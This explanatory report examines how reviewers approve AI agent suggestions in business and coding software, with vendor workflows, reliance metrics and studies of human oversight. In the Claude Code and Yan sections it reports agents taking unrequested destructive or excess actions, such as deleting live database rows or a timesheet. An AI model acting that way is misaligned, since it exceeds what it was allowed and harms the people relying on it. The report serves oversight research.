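# Human approval of AI agent suggestions in business software: when reviewers can tell a correct suggestion from a wrong one

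## How business software asks people to approve what an AI agent suggests

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out several steps in other software. Companies use business software to keep accounts, plan production, buy supplies, serve customers, manage staff and write their own programs. The largest products of this kind, enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, hold most of a company's records of this work in one place. The makers of ERP systems, including SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, now build agents into them. These agents can post an entry in the ledger, release an order to the factory or write to a customer. Such steps move money and goods, so many products ask a person to approve a step before it takes effect.

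A suggestion is anything the agent submits to a person for a decision, and the reviewer is the person who decides. At the approval step, the workflow pauses until the reviewer has decided. Reviewers can make a mistake by accepting a wrong suggestion or by rejecting a correct one. A reviewer who accepts everything never rejects a correct suggestion but accepts every wrong one, so the review adds little to the process except a delay and a record of who approved.

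### An invoice and its order

When a manufacturer orders 500 steel brackets at €4 each, what it owes depends on three records: the purchase order, which fixes the quantity and price; the goods receipt, in which the warehouse enters what arrived; and the supplier's invoice. Accountants call comparing all three a three-way match. A clerk in accounts payable used to do it by hand or with simple rules. An AI agent opens the supplier's email, reads the attached invoice, finds the order and the receipt, compares the figures and proposes a payment. According to Dynamics Communities' *Purchase Order Matching with the Business Central Payables Agent*, Microsoft's version handled basic invoices for services reasonably well when it launched in North America in autumn 2025, and version 27.3 added the three-way match that companies buying physical goods need.

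If the warehouse counts only 480 of the 500 brackets and the agent still proposes to pay the invoiced €2,000, the suggestion is €80 too high, and a reviewer who compares the invoice with the receipt will see the error. A mistake is much harder to see if the manufacturer has two open orders for 500 brackets, one for each of its plants, and the agent attaches the invoice to the wrong order. The totals agree, no check fails, and the right supplier gets the right amount, but weeks later one plant's costs look too high and the other's too low. This is a silent error, a mistake that produces no warning, failed test or other visible sign.

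### From proposal to log entry

Microsoft says the Payables Agent in Business Central, its accounting and planning product for smaller companies, prepares a complete draft of each purchase invoice for a person to review and approve. The agent stops for human help if it cannot identify the supplier or classify a line. A person must also approve riskier steps, such as creating a new supplier record or charging an unusual account. Microsoft notes that if a company doesn't give suppliers the agent's email address, its own employees are the first to check invoices for signs of fraud.

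Next, the reviewer sees a screen, which always shows only a selection of the available information. A bare version shows the supplier, the amount, the due date and two buttons. A fuller one puts the invoice beside the order and the receipt and marks the differences. The bare version doesn't show that 20 brackets are missing, so the reviewer has to open the receipt to find out. That takes a minute or two per invoice, so checking two hundred can take most of a working day.

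The reviewer then accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. Editing is useful because the reviewer can correct one detail, such as changing €2,000 to €1,920, and keep the rest of the agent's work. Products differ in what they call these choices and how much effort each one takes. Microsoft's *Account reconciliation* documents a tool for finding mismatches between a company's main ledger and its detailed ledgers. Users can reverse an earlier decision, but they must enter a reason first. This is sensible bookkeeping, though it makes changing a decision take slightly more effort than leaving it alone.

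Last, the system carries out the decision, for example by posting the invoice and scheduling the payment, and records who did what. Microsoft gives its Payables Agent its own user identity so that an auditor can tell the agent's entries from those of the staff. ServiceNow, whose software runs workflows for IT departments and other internal services, keeps a fuller record. ServiceNow's *Use an AI agent action* lists the objective that the agent received, the tasks it carried out, its messages and each tool it ran as part of that record. Such logs document the agent's work in detail but contain little about how the reviewer reached a decision. For example, an entry showing that a clerk approved an invoice at 10:42 does not show whether the clerk opened the receipt.

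### Four things a reviewer may have to approve

"Approval" covers several rather different jobs, depending on what the agent puts forward.

| What the agent puts forward | In the invoice example | What the screen typically shows |
|---|---|---|
| A recommendation: advice on a choice that the reviewer then makes | Dispute the €80 difference with the supplier | The case, the suggested choice, the alternatives, often a reason |
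| A single action: one step that the agent takes as soon as the reviewer agrees | Pay the supplier €1,920 on 30 June | The step and its main details, with buttons to allow or refuse it |
| A plan: steps that the agent intends to take | Match all of June's invoices, pay those that agree with their orders, write to the other suppliers | A list of steps in words, before any results exist |
| Finished work: the product of many steps already taken | 140 draft invoices with accounts and tax codes filled in | The product itself, sometimes with a trace, the record of the agent's steps, reasons and screenshots |

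In Microsoft's reconciliation tool, the agent recommends the most likely remedy for each mismatch, and the user chooses which remedy to apply. Depending on the type of mismatch, the user can create a correcting entry, link two transactions that belong together, or accept the difference, as people often do with rounding errors. SAP (2026) says its customs classification agent also recommends a tariff number for each product and gives its rationale, so that a specialist can review the proposal faster.

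A single action is the easiest of the four to read but often the hardest to judge, because the prompt shows one step without its context. To answer "Create supplier record for Brandt Metallbau?" correctly, a reviewer needs to know whether the company already has a record for the same firm under a slightly different name, which the prompt may not show.

A reviewer can be right to approve a plan that the agent then carries out wrongly. For example, a plan to pay every invoice that agrees with its order is sound, but approving it doesn't protect against an agent that attaches invoices to the wrong orders. Coding agents often write out a plan and wait for approval before they change a file. ERP products do something similar with rules that a user writes in advance. Oracle's *AI Agent* describes an assistant for releasing planned orders, to which the user gives a file of thresholds. Under one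 sample rule, if supplies for a customer's order will arrive more than seven days late, the assistant leaves the order for a person. Otherwise, it marks the order for release. At the end, a message gives the number of orders evaluated and the number marked. The assistant first took 200 orders at a time. An Oracle update note, also titled *AI Agent*, raises that to 4,000, so a user can now read a short rule file once and have it applied to several thousand decisions.

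Finished work gives the reviewer the most information and takes the longest to check. SAP's Accounting Accruals Agent calculates accruals, which are entries for costs that a company has incurred but not yet been billed for. It does this at the end of the period and writes the journal entries, "ready for quick review and confirmation". SAP expects the agent to cut the effort of reviewing and posting by up to half, but this is an improvement only if accountants still catch the wrong entries when they spend less time checking. SAP's Expense Automation Agent, released between April and June 2026, similarly drafts an employee's expense report, which the employee reviews and adjusts before submitting.

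### Products that ask and products that act

It can be hard to find out whether a given agent needs approval at all. Before a manufacturer releases a production order, which tells the factory to start making something, SAP's Production Planning and Operations Agent checks whether material, capacity and schedule allow it. *Should You Trust Agentic ERP and Autonomous Agents?* (2026), an article by Panorama Consulting, which advises companies on choosing ERP systems, reports that this agent can release an order without a planner's approval, but gives no source.

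SAP's product page, *Production Planning and Operations Agent*, describes an approval step. The agent checks a production order and suggests ways around any shortage, such as another component or a different date. Once the order meets all the criteria, the planner can approve it, and the agent then completes the release. SAP's highlights for the last quarter of 2025, when the agent was still in beta, give the same sequence. Other SAP texts are less precise about approval. *Joule Agents*, a short promotional text from February 2026, says the agent releases production orders "automatically". *New Joule Agents and Embedded Intelligence Supercharge Business Returns Across the Enterprise*, from October 2025, describes a production manager asking Joule, SAP's assistant, to release an order, which the agent validates and releases when conditions are met.

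The February wording could support Panorama's reading, but it fits equally well with an agent that does the clerical work after a planner has agreed, and the two descriptions that list the steps in order both include the planner's approval. On this evidence, Panorama's claim is probably wrong as a description of the standard product. But in the October version, the manager consents before the checks run, and nobody looks at the results. A company using that process could truthfully report that a person authorised every order, even though nobody had reviewed any of them.

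Oracle's agent for supplier invoices goes ahead without asking unless it detects an anomaly. Oracle's *Payables Agent for Invoice Ingestion, Compliance, and Control* describes a product in controlled availability, meaning that customers must request access, and states its aim as "near-touchless processing". As soon as an invoice enters the system, the agent tests it against every anomaly check that the company has switched on. If a check finds something, processing stops until a user cancels the invoice, corrects it or overrides the warning. All other invoices proceed through validation and towards payment. The company's ordinary payment approvals may still apply later, but nobody has to confirm the agent's reading of each invoice first. By default, the staff's work list shows only the invoices that need attention.

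This changes the reviewer's job. Microsoft's Payables Agent proposes booking an invoice, and approving the proposal brings payment to the supplier closer. With Oracle's, the reviewer judges a suspected problem, and the invoice proceeds if the reviewer disagrees with the agent. A person would see the case of the missing brackets if one of the company's checks, or the later validation, covers short deliveries, but probably nobody would see the invoice attached to the wrong plant's order.

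Many vendors let the customer or a rule decide whether a person must approve what an agent does. ServiceNow's customers can run the same agent in supervised mode, where the workflow pauses until a named user responds, or in autonomous mode, where the agent runs without input or approval. In ServiceNow's example, the agent gathers details of how a technical incident ended, and the workflow emails them once the user has responded. SAP's agent for adapting customers' old code to its newer system uses a confidence score, which is its estimate of how likely a suggestion is to be right. It applies high-confidence fixes itself and leaves the others as comments for a developer to review. Vendors are generally moving towards fewer approvals. In the guide to its Sapphire conference, SAP (2026) describes supply chains in which people keep strategic decisions and oversight while agents handle high-volume,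 urgent work.

For an agent that looks after IT systems, Microsoft recommends starting in review mode, watching the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switching to autonomous mode for the patterns that users consistently approve. It suggests keeping incidents in live systems and security alerts under review, and letting daily health checks run alone. This approach is reasonable only if reviewers would notice a wrong recommendation. If they approve recommendations without checking them, a month of unbroken approvals is very little evidence that the agent is reliable.

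### Why people follow machines too much, or too little

Doubts about that assumption are older than language models. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, published *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial process control and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they regard the human operator as slow and unreliable, but then leave that operator whatever they could not automate, especially watching the automatic system and stepping in when it fails. Research on vigilance had already found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch over a mostly uneventful display for much more than half an hour. Operators who no longer do a task by hand also lose the skill needed to take over.

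Bainbridge's third point applies most directly to approvals. If a company gives a decision to a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do so faster, a person cannot check in real time that the decision is correct. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A clerk who matched invoices all day knew which suppliers ship short and which plant uses which bracket. Once the job is only to approve matches, the clerk will know less of this each year and rely more on whether the screen looks normal.

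In a widely used 1997 paper, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished the misuse of automation, relying on it when one should not, from its disuse, ignoring it when it would help. They traced much disuse to false alarms. People who have often heard a warning go off for nothing stop paying attention to it or switch it off. The current terms are over-reliance, accepting wrong suggestions, and under-reliance, rejecting correct ones. Appropriate reliance means accepting suggestions when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. It takes some care to measure this separately from a general readiness to say yes.

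Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking other evidence, is one cause of over-reliance. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s in work on aviation. In a simulated flight task that they published with Mark Burdick in 1999, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at monitoring than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid didn't prompt them to notice. They also followed its advice when it contradicted their training and other instruments, which were fully accurate and in plain view. An accounts payable clerk can make the first error by never looking at an unflagged invoice, and the second by approving €2,000 with a receipt for 480 brackets open on the same screen.

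The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, a term Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey used in 2015 for people's reluctance to use a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Their participants chose whether a reward would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform, including its errors, chose it less often, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. In the same way, a clerk who has caught the agent making one wrong match may start redoing all its matches by hand, including the large majority that were correct.

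Which tendency is stronger in a given office depends on the task, the agent's record and the consequences of a mistake for the reviewer. Many of the largest measurements of how people treat agents' suggestions come from coding agents, which write and change programs, and browser agents, which click through websites for a user, because their users decide on many suggestions and the software records each decision.

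These measurements apply only partly to business systems. A developer has usually asked for the change under review and knows what it should do, whereas an accounts payable clerk works through a queue of invoices for other people's purchases. Tests can expose some faults in code within minutes, but no test catches an invoice matched to the wrong order. Developers can also restore yesterday's version of a file, while a company that has overpaid a supplier has to ask for the money back. And the clerk approves on the company's behalf, often as part of a formal financial control with legal weight. The acceptance rate for a coding tool, meaning the share of suggestions its users accept, is therefore a poor guide to the rate in a finance department. Findings about how a person's attention changes by the fiftieth prompt of the day should apply better.

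## Measuring whether reviewers can tell right from wrong

An acceptance rate counts right and wrong suggestions together, so it can't show whether the reviewer told them apart. To measure that, a company has to know which suggestions were wrong and whether the reviewer accepted or rejected each suggestion. Every decision then falls into one of four groups: right and accepted, right and rejected, wrong and accepted, or wrong and rejected.

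| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion is wrong | The error takes effect (over-reliance) | The reviewer has caught an error |
| Suggestion is correct | Correct work goes ahead | Correct work stops (under-reliance) |

An edit counts as a rejection if it removes the error, as when a clerk corrects €2,000 to €1,920, and as an acceptance if the error remains.

Three rates summarise the table. The error rate, e, is the share of all suggestions that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate, f, is the share of correct suggestions that the reviewer rejects. The error rate describes the agent, while c and f describe the reviewer. Together they determine how many of the suggestions that the system goes on to execute are wrong:

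share of errors among executed suggestions = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The top of the fraction is the wrong suggestions that get past the reviewer. The bottom is everything that gets past, right or wrong.

### Two clerks and a thousand invoices

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 matches between invoices and orders, and 50 of them are wrong. Karin, a clerk in accounts payable, catches 13.6% of the wrong matches and rejects 3% of the correct ones. She lets about 43 errors through among about 965 executed matches, or 4.5%, compared with 5% without review. Her colleague Tomas catches 60% of the wrong matches and rejects 6% of the correct ones. He lets 20 errors through among 913 executed matches, or 2.2%. These example rates do not come from a real accounts department.

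| | Karin | Tomas | Someone rejecting 3.5% at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 60% | 3.5% |
| False rejection rate | 3% | 6% | 3.5% |
| Errors that take effect | 43 | 20 | 48 |
| Correct matches rejected | 29 | 57 | 33 |
| Acceptance rate | 96.5% | 91.3% | 96.5% |
| Errors among executed matches | 4.5% | 2.2% | 5.0% |

Someone who never opens an invoice and rejects 3.5% of them at random would have the same 96.5% acceptance rate as Karin. A manager who sees only that rate cannot tell the two reviewers apart. Agreement rates have the same weakness in medicine. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians and found agreement with the AI as high as 81%, while the AI's effect on decision quality varied widely between kinds of diagnosis.

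The table also shows how hard it is to judge a reviewer by their rejections. Only 7 of Karin's 35 or so rejections caught a real error, and even Tomas was mistaken in 57 of his 87. Correct matches are 19 times as common as wrong ones, so rejecting a small share of the correct matches produces more rejections than catching a large share of the wrong ones.

The share of errors among executed matches is a poor measure of the reviewer too, because it depends heavily on the agent. If a new version of the agent made mistakes in only 1% of cases, Karin's figure would fall to 0.9%, below Tomas's 2.2% with the old version, although she would be no better at her job.

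All of this assumes that somebody knows which matches were wrong. In practice a company learns only of the errors that come to light, and silent errors may never be noticed. If 13 of Karin's 43 missed errors come to light, she appears to have caught 7 out of 20, or 35%, more than twice her true rate. A company can get a more accurate figure by having a second person redo a random sample of matches from scratch, including accepted ones, or by planting known errors in the queue. Both methods take a lot of work. A sample of 200 matches that Karin accepted would contain only about nine errors.

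### Discrimination and the readiness to accept

Tomas rejects more suggestions than Karin, perhaps only because he is more suspicious. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar engineering in the 1950s, separates a reviewer's tendency to reject suggestions from the ability to tell correct ones from wrong ones.

The theory supposes that each suggestion leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong suggestions look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap: some wrong matches look fine and some correct ones look odd. The reviewer has a cut-off and rejects whatever lies above it. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but if it follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the two rates are enough to calculate the distance:

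d′ = z(c) − z(f)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. For Karin, z(13.6%) is −1.10 and z(3%) is −1.88, which gives a d′ of about 0.8. Tomas's values are 0.25 and −1.55, which give a d′ of about 1.8. Someone who rejects at random has a d′ of zero, whatever their acceptance rate.

If Karin's manager tells her to be stricter and she only lowers her cut-off, her d′ stays at 0.8. To catch 60% of the errors, as Tomas does, she would have to reject about 30% of the correct matches, or about 280 invoices, compared with 57 for Tomas. To raise her d′, she needs better evidence about each match, such as the receipt beside the invoice, or a better understanding of what she sees.

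The position of the cut-off has its own measure, the criterion, which psychologists usually write as c. To avoid confusion with the catch rate it is k here:

k = −½ [z(c) + z(f)]

A positive k means that the reviewer leans towards accepting. Karin's is about 1.5 and Tomas's about 0.7. Leaning towards acceptance is often reasonable, since most suggestions are correct. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well job candidates work with AI, gives the standard formula for the best cut-off. The reviewer should reject a suggestion when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to arise from a wrong suggestion as from a correct one:

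β* = [(1 − e) / e] × [cost of a false rejection / cost of a missed error]

Each cost here includes the lost benefit of the right decision. When 5% of suggestions are wrong, the first bracket is 19, so if both mistakes cost the same, the reviewer should reject only on evidence that favours an error by at least 19 to 1. Karin and Tomas are equally cautious by this measure, because both reviewers' rates imply a cut-off of about 3.2. That cut-off is best if a missed error costs about six times as much as a false rejection. Tomas does better because he can see more, and his lower k also reflects this.

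Few reviewers see enough errors in a week for a reliable d′. A clerk who sees five wrong matches and catches none has a catch rate of 0%, for which z is minus infinity, so d′ can't be calculated. The usual remedy, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also recommends, is to add half a case to the errors caught and one case to the total, so that 0 out of 5 becomes 0.5 out of 6, or 8%. Even with this correction, five errors are very little evidence about a reviewer, so it is better to pool several batches.

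Experiments that ignore the difference between d′ and the cut-off can easily mislead. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people taking advice from an AI and finds that a general tendency to accept it improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can harm them when the person is more accurate. A screen design that makes people accept suggestions more often will therefore look like a success in any test where the AI is accurate enough. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that two designs can also produce equal accuracy while leading people to demand different amounts of evidence.

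In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of decisions in which participants relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, and the explanations changed people's willingness to follow advice by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. Because the overall score rose without any sign that people had become better at spotting bad advice, a single score for appropriate reliance still needs to be split into c and f.

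### Asking for the reviewer's own answer first

A reviewer who accepts a correct suggestion may have checked it, or may have held the same opinion all along. The catch rate and the false rejection rate treat these alike. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that separate them. The person first answers alone, then sees the AI's answer, then gives a final answer. The measures use only those cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree and one of them is right:

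relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong first answer to correct advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept against wrong advice / all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect reviewer would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues measured them in 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Participants who got advice without explanations scored 0.296 on relative AI reliance and 0.719 on relative self-reliance.

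People switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time. Against wrong advice, they kept 71.9% of their correct answers and gave up the other 28.1%. They changed their minds almost equally often whether the advice was good or bad, so their discrimination was close to zero. The researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but it mostly reflected a habit of sticking to the first answer. This is unsurprising for a task on which people working alone scored about 55%, barely better than guessing. A high relative self-reliance is a good sign only if relative AI reliance is well above 100% minus that figure.

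The measures also leave out every case in which the person and the AI start with the same answer because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can infer reliance from a decision on which both already agreed. But the omission matters a great deal for an approval step. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), by Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, reanalyses several clinical studies, including one in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed video clips of the bowel with the help of a real AI tool. By the paper's counts, the AI was wrong in 2,865 decisions. In 1,494 of these, the doctor first gave the right answer, and kept it 954 times, so relative self-reliance was 64%. In the other 1,371, the doctor first made the same mistake as the AI, and corrected it only 245 times. The catch rate over all the AI's errors was therefore 42%.

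In accounts payable, these shared mistakes are invoices that a clerk would also have attached to the wrong plant's order. A company has to count them to know how much bad data reaches its ledger. Relative self-reliance is more useful for the narrower purpose of finding out whether the agent's suggestions lead competent people to abandon correct answers.

Most approval steps don't record a first answer. A clerk, for example, opens the draft invoice with the agent's match already filled in. A company could ask clerks to match a sample of invoices before seeing the agent's proposal, but this changes the behaviour being measured. Someone who has just done the match is prepared to notice a discrepancy, and may also be reluctant to give up their own answer. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge both effects and, as an alternative, suggest predicting the missing first answers from a set of cases that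 people solved without advice.

Researchers have nevertheless settled on the two-step method. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Participants were asked for a first answer in 20 of the 22, and they were lay people or crowd workers in 20 of the 22. These experiments are therefore a rather indirect guide to ordinary approvals, where the agent proposes first and the reviewer knows the business. For those approvals, c and f from a checked sample are more informative.

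### Trust and confidence ratings

Asking reviewers whether they trust the agent can't show whether they accept its correct suggestions and reject its wrong ones. A trust rating is a single opinion about the agent as a whole, but reviewers have to judge each invoice separately. Trust ratings are still much easier to collect than evidence of which suggestions were wrong.

How much people say they rely on an AI doesn't predict very well how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between the two was 0.43, so self-reported reliance accounted for 18% of the variation in how often participants followed the AI's recommendations. That figure combines correct and wrong advice. When Schemmer and colleagues looked at the two separately, participants with more trust in the AI were more likely to switch to correct advice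 and less likely to hold out against wrong advice. More trust thus moved the cut-off for accepting advice as the theory would predict, and a company that raised its staff's trust scores could expect them to accept more suggestions, both correct and wrong.

Confidence differs slightly because reviewers can state it for each decision. If people are usually right when they feel sure and wrong when they don't, their doubts are useful for deciding which cases need a second look. But this needs testing against the correct answers. In the hotel experiment, people whose confidence rose more after they saw the advice were somewhat more likely to adopt correct advice, but no better at resisting wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis add that people may come to trust a system just because it agrees with them, though both could be wrong.

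Many researchers therefore aim for calibrated trust, which matches how trustworthy the system is. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to applying this concept to open-ended decisions. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI recommends the left path as the shorter one, and it is. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The hiker's trust was perfectly calibrated, but that reveals little about whether taking the path was a good decision or whether its length was the right thing to ask about.

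Benk and Sokol argue that calibration needs three things that such decisions lack: someone who knows the correct answer, a standard for judging the AI that stays the same while people use it, and goals and options that are settled in advance. An AI that changes what its user wants also changes the standard by which the user will judge it. They argue that defining reliance more rigorously with statistical decision theory wouldn't solve the problem, because its tools work only once someone has settled what the decision is about. They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and they don't claim that trust is irrelevant.

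Most accounting entries are problems of that kind, since someone can look up, for example, which plant ordered the brackets. It is harder to say whether a company should dispute €80 with a supplier it badly needs next month, and an auditor may have no way to establish whether an agent's advice to do so is right or wrong. For such recommendations, the objection applies to catch rates as much as to trust, since both depend on a list of correct answers. A company can still examine whether the reviewer considered the relevant facts and alternatives, but it can't put the result into the four cells.

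### Comparing the pair with each working alone

Even a reviewer who is good at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones may not improve on the agent. Testing this involves comparing the results of the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI's advice. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi consider tasks with two possible answers, where a person starts from their own opinion and changes it only to follow the AI. They prove that the person will beat the AI if they overrule it rightly more often than wrongly. For the person with advice to beat the person alone, switches to the AI's answer must correct more mistakes than they introduce.

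The endoscopists met both conditions. When the AI disagreed with them, they were right to keep their own answer 954 times and wrong to keep it 251 times. Their accuracy with the AI was 80%, compared with 77% for the doctors alone and 73% for the AI alone. Twelve radiologists who read knee scans did not meet both conditions, as they were right to keep their own answer 202 times and wrong 238 times. Their accuracy with the AI was 77%, compared with 76% for the doctors alone and 80% for the AI alone. Doctors using AI were more accurate than either the doctors or the AI alone in three of the seven clinical studies, and in all three the doctors were at least slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with.

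A much larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). This second gap was somewhat larger in tasks where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27), as reviewers do when they approve or reject a suggestion.

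The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both when people were better (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). One of the experiments used the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds in pictures, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

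These experiments predate most of today's agents, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. Newer results don't support reading that as an early sign of improvement. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and select experiments with generative AI and extract their results. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). This shortfall is based on the 171 results for which researchers had also tested the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the most unusual experiments and varies a great deal between studies, so it is weak evidence about any particular office.

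The experiments may also underestimate how well people can do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. The typical study was one session of about 30 tasks with no practice. With such feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12), and without it slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them may explain the gap. If feedback is the cause, accounts payable clerks are poorly placed to learn, because a clerk who attaches an invoice to the wrong plant's order may never find out.

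A negative average also doesn't settle whether a company should drop its approval step. Most such experiments measure accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. If all 1,000 of the agent's matches go through unreviewed, 950 are right. Karin makes the right decision in 928 cases and Tomas in 923, so Tomas ranks last even though he lets the fewest errors through. Accuracy counts delaying a correct invoice by a day for a second look as equal to charging a payment to the wrong plant. Leaving aside the time reviewers spend, Tomas's review is worthwhile if a missed error costs more than 1.9 times as much as a false rejection, and Karin's if it costs more than 4.2 times as much.

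## Approving actions one at a time

Karin's catch rate of 13.6% comes from an experiment with professional software testers, and Tomas's rate of 60% comes from one with people outside the software industry. Both experiments were published in August 2026. In both, participants approved or rejected an agent's actions through permission prompts, which are requests to approve one action just before the agent takes it.

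### What Claude Code's users approve

Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic. In manual mode, it asks the user for approval before it takes a step such as running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

Neither figure measures how often users catch mistakes. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. Someone who rejects a plan may have found a mistake or may just want something different, and rejecting it is easy before the work has started. But the gap shows that these users don't accept everything the agent proposes. A plan describes a whole piece of work, whereas permission prompts can arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, often while the developer is busy with something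 else.

Many users skip some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allow every shell command and another 43% who allow anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that users have left on.

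### One dangerous command

To measure how often people approve dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so no dangerous command ran.

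Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, a model that reads each step and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The check stopped 937 (89%). It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had rejected, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943. In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the developer Simon Willison agrees that the check is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

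The testers also got worse at blocking dangerous commands as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it published the study while making the automated check the default for most individual and team plans. The testers also had no stake in the code and would have lost nothing if the test environment had been wrecked. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission prompts and then surveyed 115 more. Among the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. Developers working on their own projects may therefore catch more than 13.6%. They may also catch less, because people usually take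 more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the command was an obvious one.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Testers who had answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have been quicker and less careful from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position at random. It also doesn't report how often the testers or the automated check stopped harmless commands in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. If the testers rejected 3% of harmless prompts, roughly the rate for users in ordinary work, their d′ was about 0.8, like Karin's.

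Anthropic also reports evidence from real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, from users who had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10, where 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. The difference is consistent with the experiment, but users choose their own mode, perhaps according to the work, so the approval prompts may not be the cause. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

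### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

People did much better in the other experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The assistant sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up the travel plans. The day's goals required 11 actions. The other 7, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had asked for, went beyond those goals. Each prompt described the action in one plain sentence, including any amount or recipient.

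The 34 people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the excess actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. Their false rejection rate was therefore about 6% and their d′ about 1.8, the figures used for Tomas. They took only about eight seconds per action.

Another 35 people first wrote standing rules. The table's last column covers only the prompts they received because of their own "ask" rules.

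| Action beyond the task | Approval rate when deciding on every action | Approval rate after writing an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 65.2% |
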